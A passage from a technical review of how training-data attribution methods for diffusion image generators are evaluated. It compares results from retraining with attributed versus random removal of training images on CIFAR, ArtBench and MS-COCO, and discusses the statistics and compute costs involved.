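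In the ArtBench-2 experiment, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion instead of training a model from scratch, as in the other two experiments. They used a technique called LoRA to train a small set of added parameters (25.5 million) on the 5,000 artworks. Their retraining repeats only this fine-tuning, so whatever Stable Diffusion had already learned about ukiyo-e prints stays in the model. The test therefore measures the influence of the fine-tuning images on top of that knowledge.

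Zheng and colleagues also compared D-TRAK with the step-by-step method of Georgiev and colleagues, using partly denoised images at steps 400 and 300. They averaged the step-by-step scores over eight models to strengthen that method, but D-TRAK, which gives one set of scores for the whole process, still had the larger effect. On CIFAR-2, the median distances at step 400 were 7.39 for D-TRAK and 6.63 for the step-by-step method; at step 300 they were 8.71 and 7.01. On ArtBench-2, they were 194.18 and 174.76 at step 400, and 195.72 and 175.06 at step 300. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over more models, perhaps 50, might improve the step-by-step scores.

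For one ArtBench-2 picture in this comparison, retraining without the images that the step-by-step method selected for step 400 produced a man with a white beard. Retraining without those it selected for step 300 produced a man with a brown beard and a hat, and retraining without D-TRAK's selection produced a still life. Because removing any one of these three different sets of 1,000 images changed the picture, passing the removal test doesn't establish that a method has found the only set of sources, or even the most important one.

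Mlodozeniec and colleagues also evaluated K-FAC influence by retraining without the highest-ranked images, and they report that it outperformed earlier methods.

### Twelve methods on MS-COCO

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on MS-COCO. They deleted 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images at a time, which is at most 3.4 percent of the data. The 110 target images were generated from captions that were not in the training set.

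They compared twelve methods. Seven measure similarity: one compares pixels, one compares captions, three compare features from CLIP, DINO or DINOv2, and two use versions of CLIP and DINO fine-tuned for attribution. Four use gradients: TRAK, D-TRAK, JourneyTRAK (the step-by-step version by Georgiev and colleagues) and DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian with little compute. The last is their own method, AbU, which unlearns the target image. For every method, they scored each photograph in both orientations and kept the higher score, because training included mirror images of the photographs.

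The table shows nine of the twelve methods, plus the random control. Each cell gives the averages for 500, 1,000 and 4,000 deletions. Loss change is in thousandths and squared pixel error is in hundredths. A larger effect means a higher loss change, a higher squared pixel error and a lower CLIP similarity.

| Images deleted | Loss change | Squared error | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 / 3.5 / 3.5 | 4.1 / 4.1 / 4.0 | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.79 |
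| Pixel similarity | 3.6 / 3.6 / 4.0 | 4.3 / 4.3 / 4.9 | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Caption similarity | 3.8 / 4.2 / 5.5 | 4.1 / 4.3 / 4.6 | 0.78 / 0.77 / 0.74 |
| CLIP image similarity | 4.2 / 4.7 / 6.4 | 4.4 / 4.6 / 5.2 | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.68 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 / 5.6 / 8.1 | 4.5 / 5.3 / 5.9 | 0.74 / 0.71 / 0.63 |
| DataInf | 3.7 / 3.7 / 3.9 | 4.1 / 4.1 / 4.2 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.78 |
| TRAK | 5.2 / 5.8 / 7.1 | 4.7 / 4.7 / 4.7 | 0.76 / 0.76 / 0.75 |
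| JourneyTRAK | 4.4 / 4.9 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.75 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 / 6.6 / 9.6 | 5.9 / 6.4 / 7.8 | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.64 |
| AbU | 5.6 / 6.7 / 9.8 | 5.1 / 5.7 / 6.1 | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.64 |

The other rows are best compared with the random row, which is almost entirely retraining noise. Pixel similarity and DataInf barely differ from random deletion at the two smaller budgets. Wang and colleagues attribute DataInf's weakness to its approximation, which suits LoRA fine-tuning better than models trained from scratch.

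The better methods have a clear effect even when less than half a percent of the data is missing. With 500 deletions chosen by AbU, the loss change is 2.1 thousandths above the random baseline. The next 500 deletions add 1.1 thousandths, and the following 3,000 add 3.1. The effect per thousand deleted images therefore falls from 4.2 thousandths to 2.2 and then to about 1.0. A ranking that puts the most influential images first should produce this decline, but it could also occur if later deletions had less left to change.

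Without the penalty that protects the rest of the model's knowledge, AbU is plain gradient ascent on the target's loss, and the images it selects are no better than random ones. The loss change stays between 3.4 and 3.5 thousandths at all three budgets. The test can therefore reject a method that seems reasonable. AbU also works better when the unlearning step updates only a small group of weights that connect the caption to the image. With 4,000 deletions, the loss change is then 9.8 thousandths, compared with 8.4 thousandths when the step updates all the weights.

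### The ranking depends on the measure

AbU has the highest loss change at every budget, but its lead over D-TRAK is so small that the two methods are level on this measure. With 4,000 deletions, the loss change is 9.8 for AbU and 9.6 for D-TRAK, each with a standard error of about 0.3. Tuning may also have slightly favored AbU, because Wang and colleagues chose the best-performing settings for their own variants but ran D-TRAK with the settings its inventors had published.

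D-TRAK is clearly ahead on squared pixel error. With 4,000 deletions, the error is 0.078 for D-TRAK and 0.061 for AbU, a gap several times larger than the standard errors (0.0030 and 0.0022). With only 500 deletions, D-TRAK reaches 0.059, close to AbU's result with 4,000. One possible reason is that deleting D-TRAK's images shifts brightness or layout, which strongly affects pixel error, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

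The results differ again when measured by CLIP similarity. With 4,000 deletions, plain DINO similarity lowers the score to 0.63, and D-TRAK and AbU both lower it to 0.64, with standard errors of about 0.01. DINO similarity uses no information about the generator, yet it does as well as the two best methods that do. Selecting and measuring with the same features doesn't explain this by itself, because selection by CLIP similarity should then benefit most, and it lowers the score only to 0.68.

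With 500 deletions, however, DINO's loss change is 4.8, compared with 5.6 for AbU and 5.4 for D-TRAK. Even with 4,000 deletions, its loss change is smaller than theirs, and its squared error is much smaller than D-TRAK's. DINO matches the other methods mainly on general content and when the most images are deleted. Deleting thousands of similar-looking photographs may remove much of what the model could learn about the subject.

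For TRAK, the measures disagree as the number of deletions rises from 500 to 4,000. The loss change grows from 5.2 to 7.1, but the squared error stays at 4.7 and CLIP similarity hardly changes. The retrained models get worse at denoising the original picture, but the images they generate don't become more different from it. JourneyTRAK has a smaller loss change than TRAK at every number of deletions, but a larger squared error. Wang and colleagues suggest that its loss change is smaller because it uses gradients only from step 400, whereas the loss covers all noise levels.

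Lin and colleagues tested how closely changes in loss track changes in the generated image. They trained a model on CIFAR-2 and regenerated 60 images, each after retraining without 1,000 randomly chosen training images. The loss change had a correlation of 0.257 with the pixel distance. The difference between the two models' noise estimates, the quantity on which DAS is based, had a correlation of 0.485. Two of the 60 pairs had the smallest loss change in the set, 0.0007, but their pixel distances were among the five largest. Because the deletions were random, much of the variation was presumably retraining noise, and the correlation might be higher when attributed images are removed. The result still supports reporting both loss-based and image-based measures.

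The number of images deleted can also change which method comes out ahead. Georgiev and colleagues found that their method outperformed CLIP similarity with up to 1,000 deletions. The MS-COCO results broadly agree at 1,000 deletions. JourneyTRAK leads CLIP image similarity on loss change (4.9 against 4.7) and squared error (5.4 against 4.6), and the two tie on the CLIP similarity measure. With 4,000 deletions, CLIP image similarity leads on loss change and by a wide margin on the CLIP similarity measure, while JourneyTRAK keeps only a small lead on squared error.

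Removing the images D-TRAK identifies has a larger effect than removing those TRAK identifies on all four datasets, in experiments by two separate groups and on every measure they used. How well AbU works is less certain, because Serrà and colleagues later found it close to chance in a pooled test on CIFAR-10.

### Whether the deletion affects only the target image

A model trained for a single target image can also be tested for changes in the other images it generates. Wang and colleagues did this with the leave-K-out models for 40 target images. From each model, they generated the target itself, pictures from the 100 captions most similar to the target's, and pictures from 99 unrelated captions.

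| Images deleted | Target | Similar captions | Unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 4,000 | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.041 |

The numbers are average squared errors. The target changes most, while pictures from similar captions change only slightly more as the budget grows. In one example, the retrained model no longer generates the target bus but generates other buses much as before. This would be hard to explain if the deletion only damaged the model's general knowledge of buses.

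CLIP similarity supports this reading. With 4,000 deletions, it falls to 0.61 for the targets but is still 0.83 for pictures from similar captions. However, the two comparison groups already differ with 500 deletions. Similarity is then 0.86 for pictures from similar captions and 0.79 for those from unrelated captions, although one would expect deletion to affect the similar captions more. Retraining evidently changes pictures of some subjects less than others, so each group should be compared with its own random-removal control, which the published comparison doesn't include.

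The rise from 0.039 to 0.046 suggests that, at larger budgets, deleting the images also begins to affect neighbouring pictures. An experimenter couldn't measure this effect after pooled removal, because that removal might also have deleted the neighbouring pictures' own sources.

### What a single retraining leaves uncertain

All these conclusions are about averages or medians. The evidence about any one image is much weaker. The standard errors that Wang and colleagues report can be used to estimate how much weaker it is.

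For AbU with 500 deletions, the average squared error is 0.051 with a standard error of 0.0021. The standard error is the spread between pictures divided by the square root of their number, so the standard deviation is

$$0.0021 \times \sqrt{110} \approx 0.022$$

The average effect, measured from the random row, is $0.051 - 0.041 = 0.010$. Ten models and 110 target images give 1,100 regenerated pictures. If the reported standard error of 0.0006 treats each picture as one observation, the standard deviation across pictures is about 0.020, or about twice the average effect. Random removal produces similar variation.

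If both sets of errors were normally distributed, these figures would imply an AUC of about 0.63 for AbU with 500 deletions, meaning that a randomly chosen picture would change more after those deletions than after random ones about 63 percent of the time. For D-TRAK with 4,000 deletions, the AUC would be about 0.85. These values are approximate because squared errors are unlikely to be exactly normal, but they show how an effect can be clear in the average of 110 pictures and still be hard to see in one.

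Some of the variation comes from differences between the generated images and the rest from chance in training. Retraining only once per generated image, with its attributed images removed, can't separate the two.

On CIFAR-2, deleting training images at random can change individual pictures a lot. In the two pairs with almost no loss change, Lin and colleagues measured pixel distances of 15.3 and 14.5 after deleting 1,000 random images. The median distance after deleting 1,000 images chosen by DAS was 10.58. If both experiments use the same scale, as they appear to, random deletion changed these two pictures more than DAS's deletions changed a typical picture. Someone who retrained only once for either picture, after deleting the top 1,000 images from some attribution method, might easily have concluded that the method worked.

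The ten random models per budget on MS-COCO could provide a fairer check on individual pictures. Each target image has ten regenerations after random removal, so an experimenter could check whether the picture generated after attributed removal is further from the original than all ten. If the attributed images had no special influence, this would still happen by chance one time in eleven, which is too often to settle a dispute about a single image. Reducing that chance to one in a hundred would take 99 random models. Those models would show that a particular deletion had an unusual result, but estimating the average size of its effect would require repeating the attributed retraining.

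### The number of retrainings

Attributed removal requires one model for each combination of target image, budget, and method. Random-removal models are extra.

| Experiment | Target images | Budgets | Methods | Share of data deleted | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID test on CIFAR-10 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0.4–2% | 450 |
| FID test on MS-COCO | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0.2–0.8% | 450 |
| TRAK and D-TRAK on a 5,000-image dataset | 60 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 120 |
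| TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS on a 5,000-image dataset | 60 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 180 |
| Twelve methods on MS-COCO | 110 | 3 | 12 | 0.4–3.4% | 3,960 |

We assume 50 target images per dataset in the rows for the FID test, and a fresh retraining for all three methods in the row for DAS.

At 16 hours per model, training Wang and colleagues' 3,960 models would take 63,360 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or more than seven years on a single processor. They report a total of about 77,000 hours for all their MS-COCO experiments. The remaining 13,600 hours or so would not cover the further variants of AbU if each variant was also tested by retraining for all 110 target images at 16 hours per model, so at least one of the figures must be approximate. The random control at the three main budgets required only 30 models, or 480 hours.

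Testing an attribution method also takes more computation than running it. AbU takes about 20 hours per target image, or about 2,200 hours for 110 images. Nearly all of that time is spent measuring the loss on the training photographs. Testing the results at three budgets takes 330 retrainings, or 5,280 hours.

Retraining takes less compute on a small dataset. With the same number of passes through the data, a model trained on 5,000 images processes about 1/24 as many images as one trained on MS-COCO. But removing 1,000 images would then delete a fifth of the dataset, and a change in the balance of classes would become a serious alternative explanation for any effect. Removing fewer images would avoid this problem, but the effect would be weaker and harder to distinguish from retraining noise.

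Repeating each attributed retraining ten times would help separate the effect from the noise for individual pictures. Doing this for the comparison of twelve methods on MS-COCO would require 39,600 models and more than 630,000 hours. Testing only one method at one budget would reduce this to 1,100 models and 17,600 hours.

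## Experiments that remove the sources of many images at once

Pooled removal requires far fewer models because each retrained model serves many target images. Serrà and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on 120 target images per dataset. Retraining a separate model for each target image and method would have required 960 models per dataset, each taking one to two days on an H100 graphics processor. Instead, they removed the images that each method identified as sources for 20 targets at a time, which required 48 models, plus six for the random control.

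### The pooled procedure

The experiments use CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 (about 50,000 artworks in ten styles) and MS-COCO, with images from the last two reduced to 64×64 pixels. The models are transformers that work directly on pixels and have 100 to 146 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 model receives no prompt, the ArtBench-10 model receives the style as a class label, and the MS-COCO model receives an encoded caption.

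1. Train a model on all 50,000 images.
2. Generate 20 target images and save the starting noise of each.
3. Score the training images for each target and take the top 2 percent, which gives 20 lists of 1,000 images.
4. Merge the lists and delete every image that appears on at least one of them.
5. Retrain from scratch on what is left.
6. Regenerate all 20 targets from their saved noise and measure how similar each is to its original, using SSIM, SSCD, LPIPS and CLIP.
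7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every other attribution method, and once with lists drawn at random.

Five more runs with new random seeds bring the total to 120 targets. On MS-COCO, 2 percent is about 2,366 images per target. The code that Serrà and colleagues released treats random selection as one more attribution method, so the control also consists of 20 merged lists. Liu and colleagues use the same procedure to test TID and TIDE.

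### From similarity scores to an AUC

Suppose a run had only five targets. After random removal, the regenerated pictures have similarities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85 to their originals. After attributed removal, they are 0.91, 0.84, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The score after random removal is higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. The three exceptions are the pairs that compare 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85 with 0.91.

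The count of 22 is also the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, which Serrà and colleagues use to judge significance. If the removals made no difference, every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only 7 of the 252 divisions would favour the random group at least this strongly, so the probability of such a result is about 3 percent.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the lowest similarity were 0.10 instead of 0.70, the AUC would still be 0.88, although one picture would have changed much more. It also ignores which scores belong to the same target. If the two lists above give the five targets in the same order, every picture changed more after attributed removal than after random removal, but the AUC is still below 1. Some pictures are more stable than others whatever the experimenter deletes, and this variation pulls the AUC towards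 0.5. A test that compared each target's score after attributed removal with its own score after random removal would probably be more sensitive.

### Results on three datasets

The table gives AUCs averaged over the four similarity measures. The first figure in each cell comes from Serrà and colleagues and the second from Liu and colleagues. A dash means they did not run the method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
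|---|---|---|---|
| Class or caption similarity | 0.566 / – | 0.549 / – | 0.629 / – |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 / 0.613 | 0.654 / 0.590 | 0.716 / 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.630 / 0.631 | 0.576 / 0.567 | 0.720 / 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 / 0.671 | 0.748 / 0.720 | 0.713 / 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.786 / 0.762 | 0.762 / 0.804 | 0.715 / 0.733 |
| Forward-INF | 0.539 / – | 0.642 / – | 0.624 / – |
| AbU | 0.548 / – | 0.510 / – | 0.531 / – |
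| MUCS | 0.897 / 0.870 | 0.843 / 0.850 | 0.757 / 0.738 |
| TID | – / 0.835 | – / 0.889 | – / 0.783 |
| TIDE | – / 0.858 | – / 0.850 | – / 0.748 |

Five methods appear in both papers, which allows fifteen comparisons. The two papers' figures differ by 0.023 on average, and the largest difference is 0.064, for CLIP similarity on ArtBench-10. On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, both papers rank MUCS first among these five methods, followed by DAS, D-TRAK and the two similarity methods. The order is unstable on MS-COCO, where MUCS leads the next best of the five by 0.037 in the first paper but by only 0.005 in the second. Even in the first paper, its advantage over the closest competitor on this dataset is statistically significant for only one of the four measures, LPIPS.

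This agreement shows that the results hold across new training runs. It is weaker evidence than a replication by an independent group, because Joan Serrà and two of his co-authors also worked on the second paper, and its models follow the code released with MUCS. An error in that code could have affected both sets of results in the same way.

Liu and colleagues report that TID outperforms MUCS on two of the three datasets. The evidence is good for ArtBench-10, where TID leads by 0.039 with standard errors of 0.009 and 0.012. On MS-COCO it leads by 0.045, but the standard errors are about 0.02 each, so the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. MUCS leads by 0.035 on CIFAR-10, with similar uncertainty. TIDE also scores higher than TID there, although it was trained only to reproduce TID's rankings, but that difference is also within the noise. TIDE's rankings for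 generated images are close to TID's, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89.

On MS-COCO, the ranking of the methods depends on the similarity measure. By CLIP similarity alone, the two methods that select images by visual resemblance beat all the others in both papers. DINO similarity has an AUC of 0.766 in the first paper and 0.811 in the second, compared with 0.715 and 0.755 for MUCS. The result was similar in the experiments that retrained a model for each target image, where DINO similarity matched D-TRAK and AbU on this measure at the largest budget. Two groups with different models and experimental designs have therefore found that removing visually similar images is an effective way to change the general content of a captioned picture.

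### Using the test to choose between design details

Both teams also used pooled removal to test the components of their own methods. The largest effect came from the noise added to images when measuring losses or gradients. The average AUC of MUCS on MS-COCO fell from 0.757 to about 0.61 when Serrà and colleagues measured losses with different noise before and after unlearning instead of the same noise. Replacing the relative change in loss with a plain subtraction lowered the AUC by about 6 percent.

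Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in TID. On CIFAR-10, its AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.758 when the target and the training images received different noise. It fell by almost the same amount, to 0.757, when they differentiated the denoising loss instead of the network's summed output, which supports the view that loss does not reliably indicate what a model generates. Adding back the correction terms from the exact derivation changed the AUC by only 0.3 percent.

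Methods that do well in the test often select different images. On ArtBench-10, D-TRAK and DAS share 61 percent of their selections, but MUCS shares only 36 percent of its selections with D-TRAK, 33 percent with DAS and 20 percent with CLIP similarity. Serrà and colleagues therefore tried combining the rankings of seven methods. The combination raised the AUC on MS-COCO from 0.757 for MUCS alone to 0.801, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.834. They weighted each method by its AUC in the same experiments, so the gain on MS-COCO needs confirming on new target images.

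### How much the pictures change

Because the AUC ignores the size of the differences, both papers also report the average change in similarity as a percentage. More negative values mean the regenerated pictures are less like the originals. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, random removal gives about −2 to −3 percent. Their figures again come second in each cell.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
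|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | −6.9 / −5.6 | −8.1 / −4.1 | −14.3 / −13.2 |
| DINO similarity | −6.0 / −6.5 | −5.2 / −3.7 | −13.8 / −14.7 |
| D-TRAK | −9.0 / −7.6 | −13.6 / −9.8 | −12.6 / −13.2 |
| DAS | −12.9 / −11.9 | −13.9 / −13.7 | −13.7 / −14.5 |
| AbU | −1.7 / – | −3.6 / – | −3.8 / – |
| MUCS | −17.6 / −16.3 | −16.8 / −16.4 | −16.2 / −15.4 |
| TID | – / −15.8 | – / −19.3 | – / −19.4 |
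| TIDE | – / −16.3 | – / −13.7 | – / −16.3 |

MUCS has nearly the same effect on all three datasets by this measure, but its AUC drops from 0.897 on CIFAR-10 to 0.757 on MS-COCO. This is probably because similarity varies more from picture to picture on MS-COCO, which makes a shift of a given size harder to detect. For the same number of pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval around the average change is ±3.2 percentage points on MS-COCO and ±2.1 on CIFAR-10. The low AUCs on MS-COCO therefore don't mean that the methods find less influential images in captioned datasets.

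Two methods can also have the same AUC but different effects on similarity. In the second paper, MUCS and TIDE both have an AUC of 0.850 on ArtBench-10, but removing the images chosen by MUCS lowers similarity by 16.4 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for TIDE.

Even in the experiment with the strongest result, some pictures stay nearly intact. On CIFAR-10, the structural similarity of the regenerated pictures is mostly between 0.8 and 1 after random removal, and between 0.4 and 0.9 after removal of the images chosen by MUCS. Pictures near 0.9 in the MUCS test changed no more than many pictures did after random removal.

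### Attributed and random removals differ in size

Liu and colleagues describe their control as equally sized. It selects as many images for each target as the attribution methods do, but the random lists overlap less than the attributed ones, so merging them deletes more distinct images. The control deletes about 33 percent of the dataset, the expected $1-0.98^{20}$, while the attribution methods delete between 21 and 32 percent. The table gives the number of distinct images deleted, averaged over the six runs.

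| Selection | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,636 | 16,589 | 39,332 |
| CLIP similarity | 13,025 | 10,349 | 34,384 |
| DINO similarity | 13,728 | 11,857 | 35,952 |
| D-TRAK | 15,586 | 13,874 | 35,154 |
| DAS | 13,758 | 14,262 | 38,006 |
| MUCS | 15,448 | 14,093 | 34,096 |
| TID | 15,419 | 14,231 | 37,467 |
| TIDE | 15,886 | 14,734 | 36,942 |

Liu and colleagues publish these counts and say the overlap explains them. They suggest that the similarity methods keep retrieving the same visually central images for different targets.

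The mismatch in training-set size probably works against the attribution methods. If a smaller training set changes pictures at all, the control's pictures should change more, because its training set is the smallest, and that would lower the AUCs. So the difference in size can't explain why the better methods beat random removal.

The number of images deleted could distort comparisons between methods, but some of the counts are close enough to rule this out. On CIFAR-10, DAS and DINO similarity delete almost the same number of images, 13,758 and 13,728, and their AUCs are 0.762 and 0.631. On ArtBench-10, D-TRAK, DAS, MUCS and TID all delete between 13,800 and 14,300 images, and their AUCs range from 0.720 to 0.889. These differences in AUC must come from which images the methods select. The comparison between CLIP similarity and TIDE on ArtBench-10 is less certain, because CLIP similarity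 deletes about 4,000 fewer images.

A control would remove the doubt if it deleted exactly as many distinct images as the method does. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) uses this control in its retraining experiments on ArtBench-2, which compare deleting the highest-scored images with balanced random deletion at the same ratio. Deleting the images that CADT, its attribution method, scored highest still had an effect consistently distinguishable from that of random deletion.

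### Deletions made for the other nineteen targets

Most of the images removed in a pooled retraining are not on any given target's list. With MUCS on CIFAR-10, pooling the lists for twenty pictures removes 15,448 training images, of which 1,000 are on the list for a given picture. The other 94 percent are removed because they are on the lists for the other nineteen pictures. If a picture changes after retraining, the removal of its own attributed images may not be the cause.

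Serrà and colleagues address part of this problem by measuring how much the lists overlap. For most methods, two targets' lists share 2 to 7 percent of their images, compared with 2 percent for random lists. They don't consider this overlap critical to the evaluation, and they conclude that the methods don't succeed by repeatedly deleting the same few "hub" images and damaging the model in general.

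That reasonably answers the worry about hubs, but it doesn't settle whether one target's deletions affect another target, which can happen even when their lists don't overlap. Suppose two of the twenty targets are red cars. The images ranked 1,001 to 2,000 for the first car might be the top 1,000 for the second, so deleting both lists would remove the first car's 2,000 most influential images. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a run with 20 targets probably contains several such pairs. For those targets, the effective budget is larger than 2 percent. Random lists also delete images chosen for other targets, but those images are no more likely than any others to matter to a given target.

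In the single-target experiments on MS-COCO, removing up to 4,000 images for one target changed pictures with similar captions only slightly more than removing 500 did. A single neighbouring list may therefore have little effect, but a pooled test has nineteen of them, and their effects could add up.

One check that needs no further retraining would be to save some extra generated pictures that are never used as targets, and regenerate them with the retrained models. If they changed as much as the targets, the method would be disturbing the model as a whole. A stricter check would retrain on a dataset that lacks nineteen of the lists but keeps the twentieth, to measure how much of the twentieth picture's change the other lists cause. This takes one more retraining for each picture checked, so it loses most of the computation saved by removing the lists together.

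### The choice of a 2 percent budget

Serrà and colleagues chose the budget by experiment to get AUCs significantly better than random while deleting less than half of the training data. They acknowledge that the ideal budget probably differs between datasets and between pictures.

Choosing the budget this way makes an AUC above 0.5 weaker evidence of a difference. If the experimenters had moved on to 2 percent because they found no difference at 1 percent, an AUC above 0.5 at 2 percent would partly reflect the search for a budget that showed one. The comparison between methods is less affected, since they all had the same budget.

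Liu and colleagues later varied the budget for TIDE on CIFAR-10. The table's third column gives the share of the dataset that deleting twenty random lists of each size would be expected to remove. The last column converts the AUC into the distance, in standard deviations, between the average attributed similarity and the average random similarity. This conversion assumes that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

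| Budget per target | AUC | Expected random deletion | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.784 | 18% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 0.858 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 3% | 0.910 | 46% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.938 | 64% | 2.2 |

TIDE is still far better than random at half the usual budget, so its success does not depend on the choice of 2 percent, and detecting it does not require deleting a third of the dataset.

The AUC rises more slowly above 3 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that influence on CIFAR-10 may not extend much beyond that share of the training images. Part of the slowdown is unavoidable because the AUC can't exceed 1. The separation has no such limit, but it also grows more slowly. Each extra percentage point adds about 0.4 up to a budget of 3 percent and about 0.14 after that. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that both models deteriorate when more than half the data is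 gone and the control's pictures start to drift as well.

The test covers one method on one dataset, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the budget, as it sometimes did in the single-target experiments on MS-COCO.

### How much evidence six runs provide

The 20 regenerated pictures in a run all come from one retrained model, so the Mann–Whitney test can count one chance effect of training twenty times. Each run also has only one random-removal model as its control. Every method in the run is compared with that model, so an unusual control raises or lowers all their AUCs together.

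The loss of information depends on how strongly the pictures from one model vary together. With a correlation of $\rho$ between them, 120 pictures in groups of 20 are worth about

$$\frac{120}{1+19\rho}$$

independent ones when estimating an average. A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce 120 to 41. The significance levels that Serrà and colleagues report assume a correlation of zero.

Liu and colleagues avoid that assumption by reporting the spread across runs, and their figures roughly indicate how serious the problem is. For structural similarity on CIFAR-10, the standard formula for independent pictures gives standard errors of 0.024 for MUCS, 0.031 for DAS and 0.034 for D-TRAK. The observed standard errors across runs were 0.025, 0.031 and 0.037. If the pictures from one model varied strongly together, the observed values should have been much larger.

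This is reassuring but not conclusive, because six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The attributed and random models also regenerate the same targets, which tends to make the AUC more stable from run to run and could hide some of the dependence. The most useful figure for comparing two methods would be the difference between their AUCs within each run. The methods share the same targets and control, so any peculiarity of the targets or the control would largely cancel out.

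### Why AbU scores near chance

AbU, the unlearning method of Wang and colleagues, did better than random deletion at every budget in their own experiments. In the pooled test, its average AUCs were 0.548, 0.510 and 0.531. With 120 independent pictures in each group, an AUC would have to exceed about 0.56 to differ significantly from 0.5. AbU exceeded that threshold on one of its twelve combinations of dataset and measure. Liu and colleagues did not run AbU, so the negative result comes from one set of experiments.

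AbU's low AUC in the pooled test on MS-COCO is probably not due to deleting too few images. The original experiments report average CLIP similarities with standard errors. If the scores are roughly normal, these give an estimated AUC of 0.72 with 1,000 images deleted and 0.85 with 4,000. The pooled test deletes 2,366 images for each target, but AbU's AUC on the same measure is 0.526.

Architecture remains a possible cause. Wang and colleagues used a latent diffusion model with a U-Net, a convolutional network, while the pooled test uses a transformer that works on pixels. Serrà and colleagues say that preliminary experiments with a U-Net, and with the older formulation of diffusion in which the network estimates the noise, gave equivalent results, but they give no figures and don't name the methods involved.

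**The weights that AbU updates.** In its best version, AbU changes only the weights that connect the caption to the image. The CIFAR-10 model doesn't use captions, so it has no such weights. But AbU still clearly beat random deletion when Wang and colleagues updated every weight in their U-Net. Deleting the 4,000 images it identified lowered CLIP similarity to 0.71, compared with 0.79 for 4,000 random images. For MUCS, updating the full transformer blocks instead of selected layers lowered the AUC by only about 3 percent. Updating less suitable weights probably makes AbU worse, but these results don't suggest that it would fall to chance.

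Serrà and colleagues tuned AbU's settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them on the other two datasets, whereas they tuned D-TRAK and DAS on each dataset. This may have put AbU at a disadvantage on ArtBench-10 and MS-COCO. Tuning doesn't explain the AUC of 0.548 on CIFAR-10, unless the search there missed the settings that work. Serrà and colleagues suggest that earlier unlearning methods may have performed poorly because of a suboptimal formulation and settings that are hard to get right.

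AbU's penalty for protecting the rest of the model's knowledge might be hard to get right. It relies on an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how much each parameter matters to the training data. Wang and colleagues sampled nearly 600,000 gradients to estimate it, and without the penalty AbU was no better than random in their own test. A poor estimate could therefore produce the result seen in the pooled experiments. The original approximation treats every parameter separately. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, found that AbU worked better with an approximation that accounts for relations between parameters. They used the same MS-COCO model and the same 110 target images as before, so this doesn't show whether the improved version would succeed on a transformer.

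**Noise in the scores.** According to Serrà and colleagues, AbU subtracts losses measured with different noise before and after unlearning. When they changed MUCS to use different noise too, it lost most of its advantage over chance on MS-COCO. This is the best-supported explanation for at least part of the failure, although the experiment changed MUCS, not AbU. Running AbU with identical noise in both measurements would test the explanation directly.

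AbU's lists for two different targets share 32 percent of their images on CIFAR-10, 40 percent on ArtBench-10 and 26 percent on MS-COCO. A large part of each score must therefore depend only on the training image. Unlearning may damage the whole model and raise the loss on the same vulnerable images every time. Alternatively, images with highly variable losses may reach the top of every list by chance when the noise differs. Forward-INF's lists also overlap, but only by 11 percent on CIFAR-10, where its AUC is 0.539, and by 3 percent on ArtBench-10, where its AUC is 0.642.

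The overlap also means that AbU deletes fewer distinct images than one might expect from the other methods. On CIFAR-10, the total is between about 2,800, if the shared images each appear on around seven lists, and 13,900, if 320 images appear on all twenty lists and the rest on only one. The random control deletes about 16,600. This gap can't explain much of the failure, because AbU still deletes all 1,000 images on each target's list, and removing even a third of the data at random changes the pictures very little.

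A coding error could also explain the near-chance AUCs. Serrà and colleagues wrote their own implementation of AbU and had it reviewed by Woosung Choi, who had co-written *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025), which applied unlearning-based attribution to a text-to-music diffusion model. The review makes a simple mistake less likely. A stronger check would be to run the new implementation on the original, publicly available MS-COCO model with the original 110 target images. If it selected the same training images as the original code, the cause would have to be the new models, the settings or the pooled design. If it selected different ones, the near-chance AUCs would be weak evidence about AbU itself.

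## Tests that avoid full retraining

Pooled removal still needs at least one complete retraining for each attribution method, and even one takes a lot of computation for the largest generators. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Shapley Values for Attributing Global Properties of Diffusion Models* that training a single diffusion model can take up to hundreds of GPU-days. At 200 GPU-days per model, testing one method at one budget on 110 target images, as in the MS-COCO experiment, would take 22,000 GPU-days, or about 60 years on one GPU. Testing every training image individually would take far more computation because, as MIT's *When AI art has no author* explains, the model would have to be retrained from scratch once for each image in the dataset, with that image left out. Commercial models train on up to about a billion images, according to Dai and Gifford (2026) in *Outputs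 of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*.

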